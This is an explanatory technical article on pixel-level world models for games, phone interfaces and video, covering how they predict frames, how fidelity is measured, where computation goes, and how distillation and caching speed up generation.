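# Pixel-Level World Models for Software Interfaces, Games and Video: Cost and Fidelity

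## What is a pixel-level world model, and what else could a model predict?

A world model is a machine-learning model that predicts what an environment will do next, given its recent past and an action. The environment might be a video game, a street filmed by a car's camera, a robot's workbench or a phone screen. A pixel-level world model makes this prediction as an image or video. Some developers use these models in place of a hand-written game engine. Others train robots and driving software inside them, or use them to preview the result of an AI agent's click.

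The idea of a world model goes back at least to 1943, when Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry mental "working models" of the world and try out actions on them first. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that several subfields build "world models" without agreeing on what such a model should predict, and it reserves the name for compressed models of how the physical world changes. Work on games and software doesn't require the environment to be physical, but it usually requires the model to take an action as input.

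### The prediction

Suppose a messaging app is open on a phone. The words "On my way" sit in the text box, and the user taps "Send". A moment later the words stand in a coloured bubble higher up and the box is empty. A world model of this phone takes in the last few screenshots and the tap, with its position on the glass, and produces the next screenshot. Each still picture in such a sequence is a frame, and the task in symbols is

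$$p(\text{next frame} \mid \text{past frames}, \text{action})$$

where the bar means "given". The p stands for probability, because the same screenshots and the same tap can have more than one sequel. If the phone has just lost its signal, the bubble comes up with a red "Not delivered" beside it, and nothing on the earlier screens need have hinted at that.

Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, present GameNGen, a system that imitates the 1993 shooter DOOM. They define the environment's hidden state (for DOOM, the contents of the program's memory) separately from the observation (the pixels on the screen). GameNGen never receives the memory. It produces frame $n$ from the earlier frames and the key presses so far, which they write as $q(o_n \mid o_{<n}, a_{\le n})$.

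Without the action, the formula describes an ordinary video generator. A player chooses the next key press only after seeing the current frame, so the model cannot generate a whole clip at once.

### Four ways to write down the next screen

Nothing in the formula forces the answer to be a picture. Here is the same tap in four formats:

| Output | After the tap on "Send" | Kind of world model |
|---|---|---|
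| A picture | A full screenshot with the new bubble in place | Pixel-level |
| Code | `<div class="sent">On my way</div>` and the rest of the page's HTML, which a browser then draws | Renderable-code |
| Words | "The message 'On my way' appears in the chat and the text box is empty." | Text |
| Numbers | (0.12, −1.87, 0.44, …), a list that encodes the new screen | Representation-space |

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?*, trained phone models for the first three formats, with two variants of the description in words. One variant describes only the change. This suits "Send", where nearly everything on the screen stays the same, but it breaks down when a tap opens a completely different page. The other variant describes the whole next screen and gives every button equal weight, so the detail that matters for the task is hard to pick out. HTML keeps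 the wording, shapes and layout, but much of the output is structural markup, and it can't synthesise a photograph. If the user sends a holiday photo, the code can only leave a placeholder for it. A generated screenshot can include the photo, but the image generators that Xu and colleagues used had learned from natural images, and they were slow and blurred small text. Experiments show that the most helpful format depends on the agent and the setting.

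The list of numbers is useless to a human reader, but another program might compare it with the list for the target screen. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) sorts models for robots in a similar order, from pixels through compact features to structured descriptions made of objects, relations or maps. It notes that pixels are easy to inspect but can take a lot of computing.

### How a model draws a frame

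A phone screenshot holds millions of colour values, so the usual first step is to shrink it with an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses the picture into a much smaller array of numbers, called the image latent, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from that array. The two networks train together to make the rebuilt picture as close as possible to the original. GameNGen uses the autoencoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion, which turns each block of 8 × 8 pixels into four numbers. A frame of 320 × 256 pixels therefore shrinks from 245,760 colour values to 5,120. This loses some fine detail, and the status bar at the bottom of the DOOM screen had visible flaws until the team retrained the decoder.

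Many recent models then cut the image latent into small patches and treat each patch as a token, the unit of input and output for a transformer. A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, recomputes each token in every layer as a weighted blend of information from the others. Training determines how much each token draws on the others. In the phone example, this lets the patch where the bubble belongs depend on the tap and on the letters in the text box.

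The new latent itself usually comes from a diffusion model, a generator that starts from random noise and removes it in repeated passes. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StatePlay*, a world model of a fighting game, use a common recipe. For training they take the latent $x_0$ of real video and mix it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_s = (1-s)\,x_0 + s\,\epsilon$$

Here $s$ runs from 0, a clean picture, to 1, pure noise. The network receives the mixture and the action, and learns to output $\epsilon - x_0$, the direction from the picture to the noise. Generation starts from pure noise and takes several steps against the predicted direction, called denoising steps, until it reaches a clean latent. The decoder then turns that latent into a picture. The random start also allows more than one outcome, so one draw of noise can end in a delivered message and another in "Not delivered". Each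 step requires another run of a large network, which accounts for much of the computation.

When the user taps something else after tapping "Send", the model generates the next frame from frames it has just generated. Generating frames in order, each conditioned on those before it, is called autoregressive generation. A sequence of predictions in which the model uses its own output as input is a rollout, and the past frames it can still use as input are its context window. GameNGen's context window is 64 frames, a little over three seconds.

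Rollouts are prone to drift. GameNGen was trained on past frames from the real game, but in a rollout the past frames contain the model's own small errors, which feed into the next frame and grow. Valevski and colleagues show that even when the player stands still, the picture deteriorates badly after 20 to 30 frames. To counter drift, they added noise to the past frames during training, so that the network learned to correct errors in them.

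### Two meanings of "latent"

Papers use the word "latent" for two things that are easy to confuse. One is an image latent, a compressed picture from which a decoder can rebuild the frame. GameNGen does nearly all its work on image latents, but it is still a pixel-level world model because it outputs a picture.

In the other usage, the latent is a description of the situation that keeps whatever is useful for predicting and choosing, and nobody need be able to turn it back into a picture. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes such a model in two lines:

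$$z_t = e(o_t), \qquad z_{t+1} \sim \hat p(\cdot \mid z_t, a_t)$$

An encoder $e$ turns the observation into a code $z$, and the model predicts the next code from the current code and the action. For the messaging app, the code might record that a message was sent and omit the wallpaper behind the bubbles. The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that the 12,288 values in a 64 × 64 colour picture typically shrink to between 32 and 256. In papers, "latent world model" generally means this second kind, though "representation-space" is less ambiguous.

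The line between pixel-level and representation-space models is blurry. Some representation-space models train with a decoder that draws the frame, but don't use it when planning. Others, called joint-embedding predictive models, have no such decoder. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) compares types of latent space as a basis for robot world models, and decodes the rollouts into pictures to help score them. The word "latent" is also ambiguous, since Valevski and colleagues call DOOM's program memory a "latent state" in the older sense of hidden.

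### A short history

Modern work on world models starts with *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which compressed each frame of a simple racing game into 32 numbers, or 64 for a scene from DOOM, and trained a recurrent network (one that carries a running memory from step to step) to predict the next numbers from the current ones and the action. Ha and Schmidhuber then trained a tiny agent entirely inside the predicted DOOM, which they called its dream. In the real game, the agent survived for about 1,100 time steps, compared with the 750 that counted as solving the task. GameGAN imitated games with another type of network in 2020. Diffusion became the main approach in 2024, when GameNGen ran DOOM at 20 frames per second on a single Google AI chip, DIAMOND simulated Atari games and later the shooter Counter-Strike, and the companies Decart and Etched released Oasis, a playable imitation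 of Minecraft. The same year, Google DeepMind's Genie learned controllable worlds from video with no record of the players' actions. Its successor Genie 3, from 2025, generates an environment frame by frame as the user moves through it, and Genie 4 has followed. By 2026, several openly released interactive models were also available, including Matrix-Game 3.0, HY-World 1.5 and LingBot-World.

### Visual, action and state fidelity

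Ha and Schmidhuber's model of DOOM, the first of these systems, did not keep the number of monsters consistent, and some agents learned to move in a way that made fireballs vanish in mid-air. With the model's randomness turned almost off, the monsters stopped shooting. An agent trained at that setting survived 2,086 of a possible 2,100 steps in the model but 193 in the real game, fewer than the 210 of an agent pressing buttons at random. At another setting the model was good enough to train in, and the look of the frames had little to do with the difference.

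A model's predictions can be faithful in three ways. Visual fidelity is whether the picture looks right, with crisp letters, the app's own colours and a keyboard with its keys in order. Action fidelity is whether the picture shows what the action would cause. If the user tapped "Send", a flawless screenshot of the attachment menu lacks action fidelity. State fidelity is whether the model preserves facts that are not on screen. If the user goes back to the list of chats and reopens the conversation a minute later, "On my way" should still be there, once, and addressed to the same person.

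The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) uses slightly different categories: perceptual quality, correct game mechanics and persistent state, with obedience to commands applying across all three. The categories overlap. For example, the result of tapping "Send" depends on whether the phone has a signal, so a model that loses track of hidden facts will eventually get consequences wrong too.

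Still, the model with the better-looking video does not always follow actions better. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026) compared two driving models, Vista and Epona. Vista made the better-looking video, but Epona did better on every measure of following the steering commands and took longer to degrade. This one pair of models shows that the two rankings can reverse, but not how often they do.

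Lin and colleagues give a cleaner example because they measured all of it on one game, *Street Fighter 3*. They compared StatePlay, which predicts health, skill meters and the timer alongside the picture, with ReactiveGWM, an existing model that they trained further on their own data. ReactiveGWM carried out 95% of movement commands and all the attack commands, and its pictures were about as close to the real game as StatePlay's. But it got the rules right in only about 60% of clips. For example, a fighter with no health left went on attacking, and a beaten player celebrated a win. StatePlay got the rules right in about 80% of clips, though it followed commands slightly less reliably.

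GameNGen can look realistic without reliably remembering the game's state. Human raters who saw its short clips side by side with clips of the real DOOM picked out the real game 58 to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But it may generate an enemy if the player keeps firing at nothing, because firing in its training data usually meant that an enemy was there.

### The usual measures and their blind spots

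The oldest measure in common use is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. It needs the true next frame for comparison. Take the difference between each predicted pixel value and the true one, square it, and average over the frame to get the mean squared error (MSE). Then

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\mathrm{MAX}^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

where MAX is the largest possible pixel value, usually 255. The unit is the decibel and higher is better. GameNGen's 29.4 works out at a typical error of about 9 on the 255 scale, which Valevski and colleagues liken to a heavily compressed JPEG.

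PSNR weights every pixel equally, which is a serious flaw for phone screens. If a predicted screenshot of 1080 × 2400 pixels is perfect except for a small, incorrect "Not delivered" whose letters cover 1,600 pixels, each off by 200, it scores about 34 decibels. That is well above GameNGen's score, even though the screen is wrong about the one thing the user wanted to know. A correct chat that sits a few pixels too low is penalised along every edge. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) points out that PSNR can also favour blurred averages over sharp but uncertain futures. When the message might or might not have been delivered, a grey blur halfway between "Delivered" and "Not delivered" has a lower expected squared error than a sharp prediction of either.

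LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) deals with the blur. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced it as a way to compare two images by the internal signals they produce in an image-recognition network, instead of by their pixels. A lower score means a closer match. The researchers tuned the comparison on 484,000 human judgements, most of them about which of two distorted patches was closer to an original. The patches were only 64 × 64 pixels, partly to keep the meaning of the scene from affecting the judgements, so LPIPS is unlikely to penalise a wrong word in the right font. Measures that use such signals to compare whole pictures can also miss errors in detail. In tests by Xu and colleagues, one set of diffusion-made screenshots scored 82 out of 100 for overall resemblance, as measured by one such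 network, but 32 for whether individual screen elements matched.

Both measures compare each generated frame with a true one, which becomes a problem in a long rollout. GameNGen's player soon moves at a slightly different speed from the real one, so the two videos diverge and the per-frame scores get worse, although the generated game still looks like DOOM.

The Fréchet video distance, FVD, avoids matching frames one to one. Unterthiner, Marinier and van Steenkiste (2018), in *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video*, proposed comparing a whole set of real clips with a whole set of generated ones. A network trained to recognise human actions in video turns each clip into a list of features. Each set then has an average $\mu$ and a table of spreads and correlations $\Sigma$, and the score is the distance between the two bell curves that these describe:

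$$\mathrm{FVD} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

with $r$ for real and $g$ for generated. Lower is better. FVD agreed well with human raters in the original study, but later work has been hard on it. *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* (2024) found that badly corrupted motion raises the score only slightly, and that picking out generated videos with no motion in them can lower it drastically. *Generating Long Videos of Dynamic Scenes* (2022) found it "essentially blind" to content that repeats unrealistically. Luo, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond FVD*, add that the features do not follow a bell curve in the first place and that a reliable score takes impractically many clips.

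A more basic objection to using FVD for world models is that its formula doesn't include the action. Suppose a model always swaps the results of tapping "Send" and "Delete". If users tap the two equally often from similar screens, the generated set contains the same mixture of clips as without the swap, and FVD hardly changes.

The remaining measure is judgement by a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text and answers in text. The judge receives the predicted screen or clip, often with the action and a reference picture, and gives marks or answers questions such as whether the message was sent or the text box is empty. Of the common automatic measures, this is the only one that can take into account what the action was supposed to do. It is also noisy. Lin and colleagues gave the same clips to two judges, one that watched the full video and one that saw 24 still frames, and for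 one model the verdicts were 49% and 58% correct. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* reports a test on ordinary coded games written by AI agents, using human labels as the standard. A judge that watched video reached 78% balanced accuracy (the average of its hit rates on working and on broken behaviour), and checks that ran the game's code reached 93%.

A generated phone has no code to run and no message database to query, so tests of state fidelity have to be indirect. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) trains small readout networks to recover quantities of the game state from the model's internal signals. *LongWM-Bench* (2026) scores how well a model remembers a place when it returns there, separately from picture quality and how well the model follows commands. The equivalent test on the phone would be to leave the chat, reopen it and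 check whether the message is still there.

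## Where does the computing go when a model generates a frame?

Most of the computing goes into the transformer that removes the noise. The amount depends mainly on the number of tokens and how many times they pass through the network. Attending to the context window and decoding the result into pixels also take computing. Decoding can take a negligible share of the time in a slow model and more than half in a fast one.

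### Counting tokens

The autoencoder of Wan 2.1, an open video model on which many of the systems below are built, shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of 8 and packs four video frames into one latent frame. One second of 1280 × 720 video at 24 frames per second therefore becomes six latent frames, each a grid of 160 × 90. The transformer groups each grid into patches of 2 × 2, which gives 80 × 45 = 3,600 tokens per latent frame and 6 × 3,600 = 21,600 tokens per second of video.

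Every denoising step sends all these tokens through the whole network again. If one token going once through the network counts as one token pass, then

$$\text{token passes per second of video} = \frac{H}{16}\cdot\frac{W}{16}\cdot\frac{F}{4}\cdot S\cdot g$$

where $H$ and $W$ are the height and width in pixels, $F$ is the number of frames per second and $S$ is the number of denoising steps. The factor $g$ is 2 if the model uses classifier-free guidance, explained below, and 1 if it doesn't. Forty steps with guidance make 1,728,000 token passes for each second of video. Four steps without guidance make 86,400, which is twenty times fewer. Developers usually get from the first setting to the second by distillation, which trains a fast model to reproduce in a few steps what a slower one does in many.

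### Why guidance doubles the work

Classifier-free guidance makes a diffusion model follow its instructions more closely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, run the network twice at each step, once with the condition $c$ and once without it, and combine the two predictions of the noise:

$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon(z, c) - w\,\epsilon(z)$$

Here $z$ is the noisy picture, $w$ is the guidance strength, and $c$ is the condition, which in the phone example could be the tap on "Send". The difference between the two predictions is the network's estimate of the tap's effect, and a larger $w$ exaggerates it. One network can make both predictions because training blanks out the condition at random. Blanking it in 10% or 20% of examples worked about equally well, and 50% worked worse.

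Classifier-free guidance gets its name from an older method that needed a separate image classifier to steer the generator. Ho and Salimans tested it on small labelled photographs. On a measure that rewards pictures a classifier can easily recognise, the model scored 54 without guidance and 260 at a guidance strength of $w = 4$. But the pictures also became more alike, and their statistical distance from real photographs rose from a low of 1.6 at $w = 0.1$ to 26 at $w = 4$. For a world model, this loss of variety could distort how often each outcome comes up, such as a message failing to send.

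Running the network twice per step can cancel the benefit of guidance. On larger pictures, the guided model beat the older method at the same number of steps, with a distance of 2.43 against 2.97 (lower is better). When Ho and Salimans halved its steps so that both methods ran the network the same number of times, its best distance was 3.02.

### Why attention grows faster than the picture

Token passes don't all cost the same. In each layer, the network does some work on each token separately and some work comparing it with other tokens. The comparison is attention, the weighted blending described earlier. Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025), in *Video Killed the Energy Budget*, counted the arithmetic for the version of Wan 2.1 with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Leaving out small terms for the text prompt, one layer takes

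$$28\,\ell d^2 + 4\,\ell^2 d$$

operations, where $\ell$ is the number of tokens and $d$ is how many numbers the network uses to represent each one, 2,048 in their count. The second term is attention between the video tokens. The two terms are equal when $\ell = 7d$, or about 14,000 tokens, which is only four latent frames at 1280 × 720. Wan normally generates a whole clip of about five seconds at once. That makes 21 latent frames and 75,600 tokens, at which point attention takes five times as much arithmetic as everything else.

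Delavande and colleagues then timed the model on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU (graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most of these models). They varied the resolution from 256 × 256 to 3520 × 1980, the length from 4 to 100 frames and the steps from 1 to 200. Time rose in proportion to the steps, as predicted, with an average error of 2%. It rose with the square of the picture area and the square of the length, with average errors of 14% and 10.5%. Doubling both height and width therefore makes generation take about 16 times as long. The default clip, which lasts a little over five seconds, took 410 seconds to generate with 50 steps and guidance. These timings test the formula's prediction of how time grows, but not its prediction of absolute times, because the researchers fitted the chip's effective speed to the same timings.

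An interactive model generates one or a few latent frames at a time, and the new tokens use information from the finished ones. Each layer computes a key and a value for every token. It compares each new token with the keys to set a weight for each older token, then blends the values using those weights. Finished frames don't change, so the system stores their keys and values in a KV cache. With the cache, the old tokens don't need to go through the network again, but the network still has to compare every new token with all of them.

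With $n$ new tokens and $m$ stored ones, a layer makes $n(n+m)$ comparisons. Here is the count for one denoising step of one latent frame, at 24 frames per second:

| Picture | Context window | New tokens | Tokens to compare each with | Comparisons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1280 × 720 | 20 latent frames (3.3 s) | 3,600 | 75,600 | 272 million |
| 1280 × 720 | 40 latent frames (6.7 s) | 3,600 | 147,600 | 531 million |
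| 2560 × 1440 | 20 latent frames (3.3 s) | 14,400 | 302,400 | 4.4 billion |
| 2560 × 1440 | 40 latent frames (6.7 s) | 14,400 | 590,400 | 8.5 billion |

Doubling the window roughly doubles the comparisons. Doubling the height and width multiplies them by 16, because there are four times as many new tokens and each is compared with four times as many tokens. Much of this growth appears in measured run times. *Speculative Sampling in Interactive Video Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one run of the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan model over 21 latent frames took 1.4 seconds at 832 × 480 and 6.4 seconds at 1280 × 720, which is 4.6 times as long for 2.3 times as many tokens.

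If a system keeps every past frame, each new frame takes more computation than the last, and the total can grow with the square of the rollout's length, according to *Fast Autoregressive Video Diffusion and World Models with Temporal Cache Compression* (2026). *WorldKV* (2026) gives 880 tokens per frame for the game model Matrix-Game 2.0 and 1,560 for LingBot-World, which add up to hundreds of thousands over a minute of video. The stored keys and values also fill the chip's memory, taking about 34 gigabytes for five seconds of 480-line video in an example from *Quant VideoGen* (2026), while the model takes 27.

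Most systems therefore cap the window, which reduces state fidelity. If the user reopens a conversation after a minute, it lies outside a window of a few seconds, and the model has to guess what it contained. *HeadCast* (2026) describes how, at high resolution, even a capped window holds enough tokens to keep generation slow, while a shorter one discards what keeps the scene consistent. One compromise is to retrieve old frames selectively. *WorldCam* (Nam, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a game world model, looks up old latent frames showing the place the player has returned to and adds them to the input. Each of these frames adds its full number of tokens.

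### Why fast generation can still feel slow

Throughput is the number of frames a system produces per second. Latency is the delay between an input and the first frame that responds to it. A model that makes a 30-frame clip in one second has a throughput of 30 frames per second, but a player who presses a key waits a second to see the effect. *FastFrames* (Chou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that frame rate is a poor measure of whether a model is interactive.

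Huang and colleagues break the delay into three parts:

$$L = R + C + Q$$

$R$ is the wait until the system starts generating with the new input, $C$ is the generation time, and $Q$ is the wait until the player software reaches the new frames. If the system makes video in chunks of $T$ seconds and can switch to new content only between chunks, then $R + Q$ averages at least $T/2$ for inputs that arrive at random moments, however fast the chip is. At 24 frames per second, a chunk of 21 latent frames lasts 3.5 seconds, so the average wait is at least 1.75 seconds, not counting computing time. For a chunk of three latent frames, the average wait is at least 0.25 seconds.

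Huang and colleagues served the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan model to simulated users who changed their instructions once or twice a minute. With large chunks, the video never stalled and the GPUs were busy only 17% of the time, but the median response time was 3.2 seconds. Small chunks reduced it to 1.1 seconds but kept the GPUs busy half the time. A scheduling change that let the system discard frames it had generated but not yet shown cut the median for large chunks to 1.3 seconds.

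Generating one latent frame at a time would give the shortest wait, but it uses the hardware less efficiently. On one GPU, generating one latent frame took 77.5 milliseconds (ms), while generating three together took 159 ms, or 53 ms each. *ABot-World-0* (2026) explains that a model working frame by frame needs a full set of denoising steps for each frame, while a chunk spreads the computation for attention and decoding across its frames. Larger chunks also looked better in tests by Huang and colleagues. On VBench, which automatically scores generated video out of 100, the version that made one latent frame at a time scored 79.0, compared with 81.7 for chunks of three and 82.1 for chunks of 21.

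Compression in time also limits how often a model can respond to input. One latent frame covers four video frames, so at 24 frames per second a model can respond only six times a second, even with the smallest chunk. *Back to Pixels* (2026) presents PixVid, a model that avoids this limit by generating pixels directly, one video frame at a time, with some loss of throughput.

Published latencies are hard to compare because researchers measure different things. The survey *Accelerating Inference in Diffusion and Flow-Matching Models* (2026) separates the delay before the first frame, the steady frame rate and the jitter, which is how unevenly frames arrive. *Causal Forcing++* (2026) reports the same latency for its fast video model, 270 ms, whether the model uses one, two or four steps. A footnote explains that this figure is for the first frame, which always gets four steps. The published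 latency for Self-Forcing, an earlier system, is an average over a whole video, including the early frames, which take less computation because the cache is still nearly empty.

### FastFrames: cutting 272 milliseconds to 36

Chou and colleagues at Apple and Cornell University set a target of 50 ms from input to response. In studies of human-computer interaction, the shortest delay that people notice is about 50 to 60 ms. To find what kept models from meeting the target, they timed the two-step version of Causal Forcing++, the fastest comparable model they knew of. It has 1.3 billion parameters, builds on Wan 2.1 and generates one latent frame at a time. They ran it at 832 × 480 pixels with a full context window on one Nvidia B200, a newer chip than the H100.

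At this size a latent frame has 1,560 tokens, and the window of 21 latent frames holds 32,760. Generating a frame has three stages:

- Cache update. The last denoising step leaves behind keys and values that it computed from a slightly noisy picture. The system runs the whole network once more on the finished latent to replace them, and ignores the picture this run produces.
- Sampling. The network runs twice, once for each denoising step.
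- Pixel rendering. The decoder turns the latent frame into four video frames.

One run of the network took 41.6 ms. The table shows the time for each stage before and after the changes.

| Stage | Causal Forcing++ | FastFrames | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache update | 41.6 ms | 2 ms | 40 ms |
| Sampling, two steps | 83.2 ms | 32.8 ms | 50 ms |
| Pixel rendering | 147 ms | 1 ms | 146 ms |
| Total | 271.8 ms | 36 ms | 236 ms |

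Denoising, the stage that distillation speeds up, took only 30% of the original time. Cutting it to a single step would have saved 15% and made the pictures much worse. Decoding took nearly three times the 50 ms budget. In the 50-step model that Delavande and colleagues timed, decoding took only a small share of the time, because the decoder runs once per frame no matter how many denoising steps come before it.

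The old decoder has only 73 million parameters, but it is slow because it enlarges the picture in stages and processes every position at each size. At full size, four frames of 832 × 480 contain about 1.6 million positions. Chou and colleagues first tried replacing it with a single layer that converts each token directly into pixels. The result was blurry but recognisable, which suggested that the transformer had already determined most of the picture. Their final decoder has 64 million parameters, but it does all its processing on the small grid of 52 × 30 tokens and expands to full size only in the last layer. They trained it first to copy the old decoder's output, then to produce frames that a second network could not distinguish from real video. The first stage took 32 GPUs about a week. The old decoder works with any model in the Wan 2.1 family, while the new one needs separate training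 for each model.

When the team left out the cache update, faces and objects changed as the video went on. Training the model to use the noisy keys and values still left visible flaws, such as distorted fingers. So they trained a small network that corrects the keys and values in about 2 ms.

Each run of the denoising network dropped from 41.6 ms to 16.4 ms with no change to the trained network itself. The speedup came from reusing memory and calculations that don't change between runs, reducing the overhead of launching work on the GPU, and splitting the 32,760 stored tokens into five groups that the chip processes in parallel. By Delavande and colleagues' formula, attention to those stored tokens makes up roughly three quarters of the arithmetic in each run.

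The loss of quality was small on most measures. FastFrames scored 84.23 on VBench and Causal Forcing++ scored 84.11, a difference within the normal variation between runs. FastFrames had a slightly better FVD. But the old decoder scored better on a measure of smooth motion and with a model trained to predict human preferences. Because the denoising network is unchanged, users who don't mind waiting can switch back to the old decoder.

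The model's speed depends on low resolution and expensive chips. At 1280 × 720, the model took 127 ms, well over the target, because the time for each run of the network rose from 16 to 60 ms. On the older H100, a run at the smaller size took 25 ms. A larger version with 14 billion parameters, which produces more realistic light and more legible text, took 158 ms on one B200 and 45 ms on eight.

The 36 ms also covers only generation time, $C$ in the formula above. Each response is four video frames, which last 250 ms at 16 frames per second, the rate at which Huang and colleagues tested the same Wan model. If new frames have to wait for the old ones to finish playing, the average delay would be at least 160 ms. A player that skips frames could respond sooner, but the motion would jump.

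Chou and colleagues also tested whether people notice the difference. They applied their changes to LingBot, a 1.3-billion-parameter video model that lets the user steer the camera, which cut its latency from 1,085 to 224 ms on one GPU and to 52 ms on eight. Participants steered each version towards a target view for 30 seconds, then compared the two without knowing which was which. In 74 responses, 72% called the faster version more responsive and 9% chose the original, while 47% called the faster version more controllable and 24% chose the original. But participants got no closer to the target with the faster version, ending at an average LPIPS distance of 0.46 from the target view, compared with 0.44 for the original.

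### How much less a short answer costs

When the user taps "Send", almost nothing on the screen changes, but a pixel-level model still generates the whole picture. If it compresses images as Wan does, a 1080 × 2400 phone screenshot becomes about 10,200 tokens. Forty denoising steps with guidance, which runs the network twice per step, take about 816,000 token passes, whether the tap adds one message bubble or opens a new app. A text world model that describes only the change might write 20 tokens, which takes 20 token passes in addition to reading the current screen. The difference in time is smaller than the difference in passes, because a language model writes its tokens one after another, while a picture's tokens go through the network together.

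In Xu and colleagues' tests, a phone agent proposed three possible actions and then chose one. Choosing took about as long with short text predictions as without a world model. It took 1.7 times as long with predicted interface code and about 550 times as long with screenshots from a 40-step diffusion model.

A representation-space model can use even less computing, since it doesn't have to generate code or an image. Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents*, trained a network to score possible actions and predict a compact description of the next screen. They remove the part that makes the prediction when the agent is running. The rest of the network reads the screenshot, the goal and all the candidate actions, and scores every candidate in a single run. With GPT-5.6 as the agent, adding this network made each decision take 1.3 times as long as the agent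 alone, compared with 8 times for a model that wrote code and 119 times for a diffusion model. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, which was slower on its own, the diffusion model made each decision take 24 times as long.

Xu and colleagues found that diffusion lagged behind code by a factor of more than 300, while Yu and colleagues, who took their diffusion approach from Xu and colleagues, found a factor of about 15. Differences in hardware or in the number of images generated at once might explain the discrepancy. Both comparisons also favor code, because the worked example suggests that a four-step diffusion model without guidance would need a twentieth of the token passes. For the phone screenshot, that is still about 40,800 passes, some 2,000 times as many as the 20-token description needs for its output.

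## How has generation been made faster, and what was given up?

Developers made most fast pixel-level world models by retraining slow video generators. The retraining keeps much of what the generator learned from ordinary video but changes how it makes frames, and each change worsens picture quality, control or memory.

### Making the frames in order

A standard video generator denoises a whole clip at once and is bidirectional, meaning that each token can draw on every other token, including those from later frames. An interactive model can draw only on earlier frames.

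*minWM* (2026) presents an open-source toolkit that converts bidirectional generators into world models with a steerable camera. Its developers applied it to Wan 2.1 with 1.3 billion parameters and to HY1.5, a generator with 8 billion. They first trained each one to follow camera movements, then converted it in three stages:

1. Autoregressive diffusion. The model trains on real video, but a token can draw only on its own chunk and earlier ones. Afterwards the model can generate video in order, though it still needs many denoising steps.
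2. Trajectory distillation. A copy of the model learns to reach a clean picture in four steps.
3. Distribution matching. The fast copy generates whole clips, and further training makes them resemble the bidirectional model's clips.

The table gives the wait for the first frame of a 77-frame clip at 832 × 480 on one Nvidia A800, a data-centre GPU, excluding decoding time.

| Version | HY1.5 | Wan 2.1 |
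|---|---|---|
| Whole clip at once, many steps | 771 s | 269 s |
| In order, many steps | 81 s | 28.7 s |
| In order, four steps | 3.4 s | 1.1 s |

Generating the clip in order cut the wait by a factor of about 9.5, largely because the model had to finish only four of the 20 latent frames before it could show anything. It still had to generate the other 16, so the saving in total computation is smaller. Using fewer steps then cut the wait by another factor of about 24. Even so, four latent frames cover at most 16 video frames, or one second at 16 frames per second, so the converted Wan model took longer to generate its first chunk on this chip than the chunk takes to play.

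### Training on real frames, running on generated ones

In the first stage, the model learns to predict each chunk from the real frames before it, a method known as teacher forcing. In use, it has only its own generated frames. This mismatch is called exposure bias, and it is why GameNGen's picture deteriorated so quickly when it was trained without added noise.

Hu, Volhejn and colleagues (2026) measured the damage in *MIRA*, their world model of Rocket League, a game in which cars play football. They trained two one-billion-parameter versions that differed only in training method. One used teacher forcing, and the other used diffusion forcing, which adds a separate random amount of noise to every frame of the training clip so that the model learns to predict from an imperfect past. Four seconds into a rollout, the FVD was 944 with teacher forcing and 163 with diffusion forcing. By the end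 of a five-minute rollout, single frames from the teacher-forced version were about ten times as far from real ones as those from the diffusion-forced version, by a similar measure.

Random noise substitutes for the model's own mistakes but doesn't look like them. In a rollout, the sky might slowly turn green or a car might sink into the pitch. Self-forcing methods therefore have the model generate rollouts during training and correct it based on its errors in them.

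It is hard to define the correct version of a rollout because more than one outcome may be possible. A message might arrive in the training video, for example, but show "Not delivered" in the model's rollout. Self-forcing therefore compares rollouts as a group with the output of a stronger model, rather than penalising each one for differing from the recording. The third stage of *minWM* trains a four-step model this way, which reduces drift while keeping generation fast.

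### Cutting the denoising steps

A trajectory is the path from pure noise to a clean image. In trajectory distillation, a teacher model follows many trajectories in small steps and saves points along the way. A student model then learns to go from a saved point to the end of the trajectory in one step.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causal Forcing* why the choice of teacher matters. At this stage, an earlier system, Self Forcing, used a bidirectional teacher, whose finished frames also depend on the noise in later frames. The student doesn't receive that noise, so the same noisy frame with the same past can lead to several clean frames, and a student trained to minimise its average error produces a blend of them. If the teacher works in order, as the student does, each noisy frame and its past lead to exactly one clean frame. Zhu and colleagues switched to such a teacher and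 kept Self Forcing's final stage. Their model scored 19.3% higher than Self Forcing for amount of movement, 16.7% higher for following instructions and 8.7% higher on VisionReward, which predicts human preferences.

Saving all those paths takes time and disk space. *Causal Forcing++* avoids this with consistency distillation. The teacher takes one small step from a noisy frame, and the student learns to predict the same finished frame from the points before and after that step. If the predictions match for every pair of neighbouring points, the whole path leads to one picture. *Causal Forcing++* also reports better quality than trajectory distillation, and attributes the improvement to the smaller gap between the points it compares.

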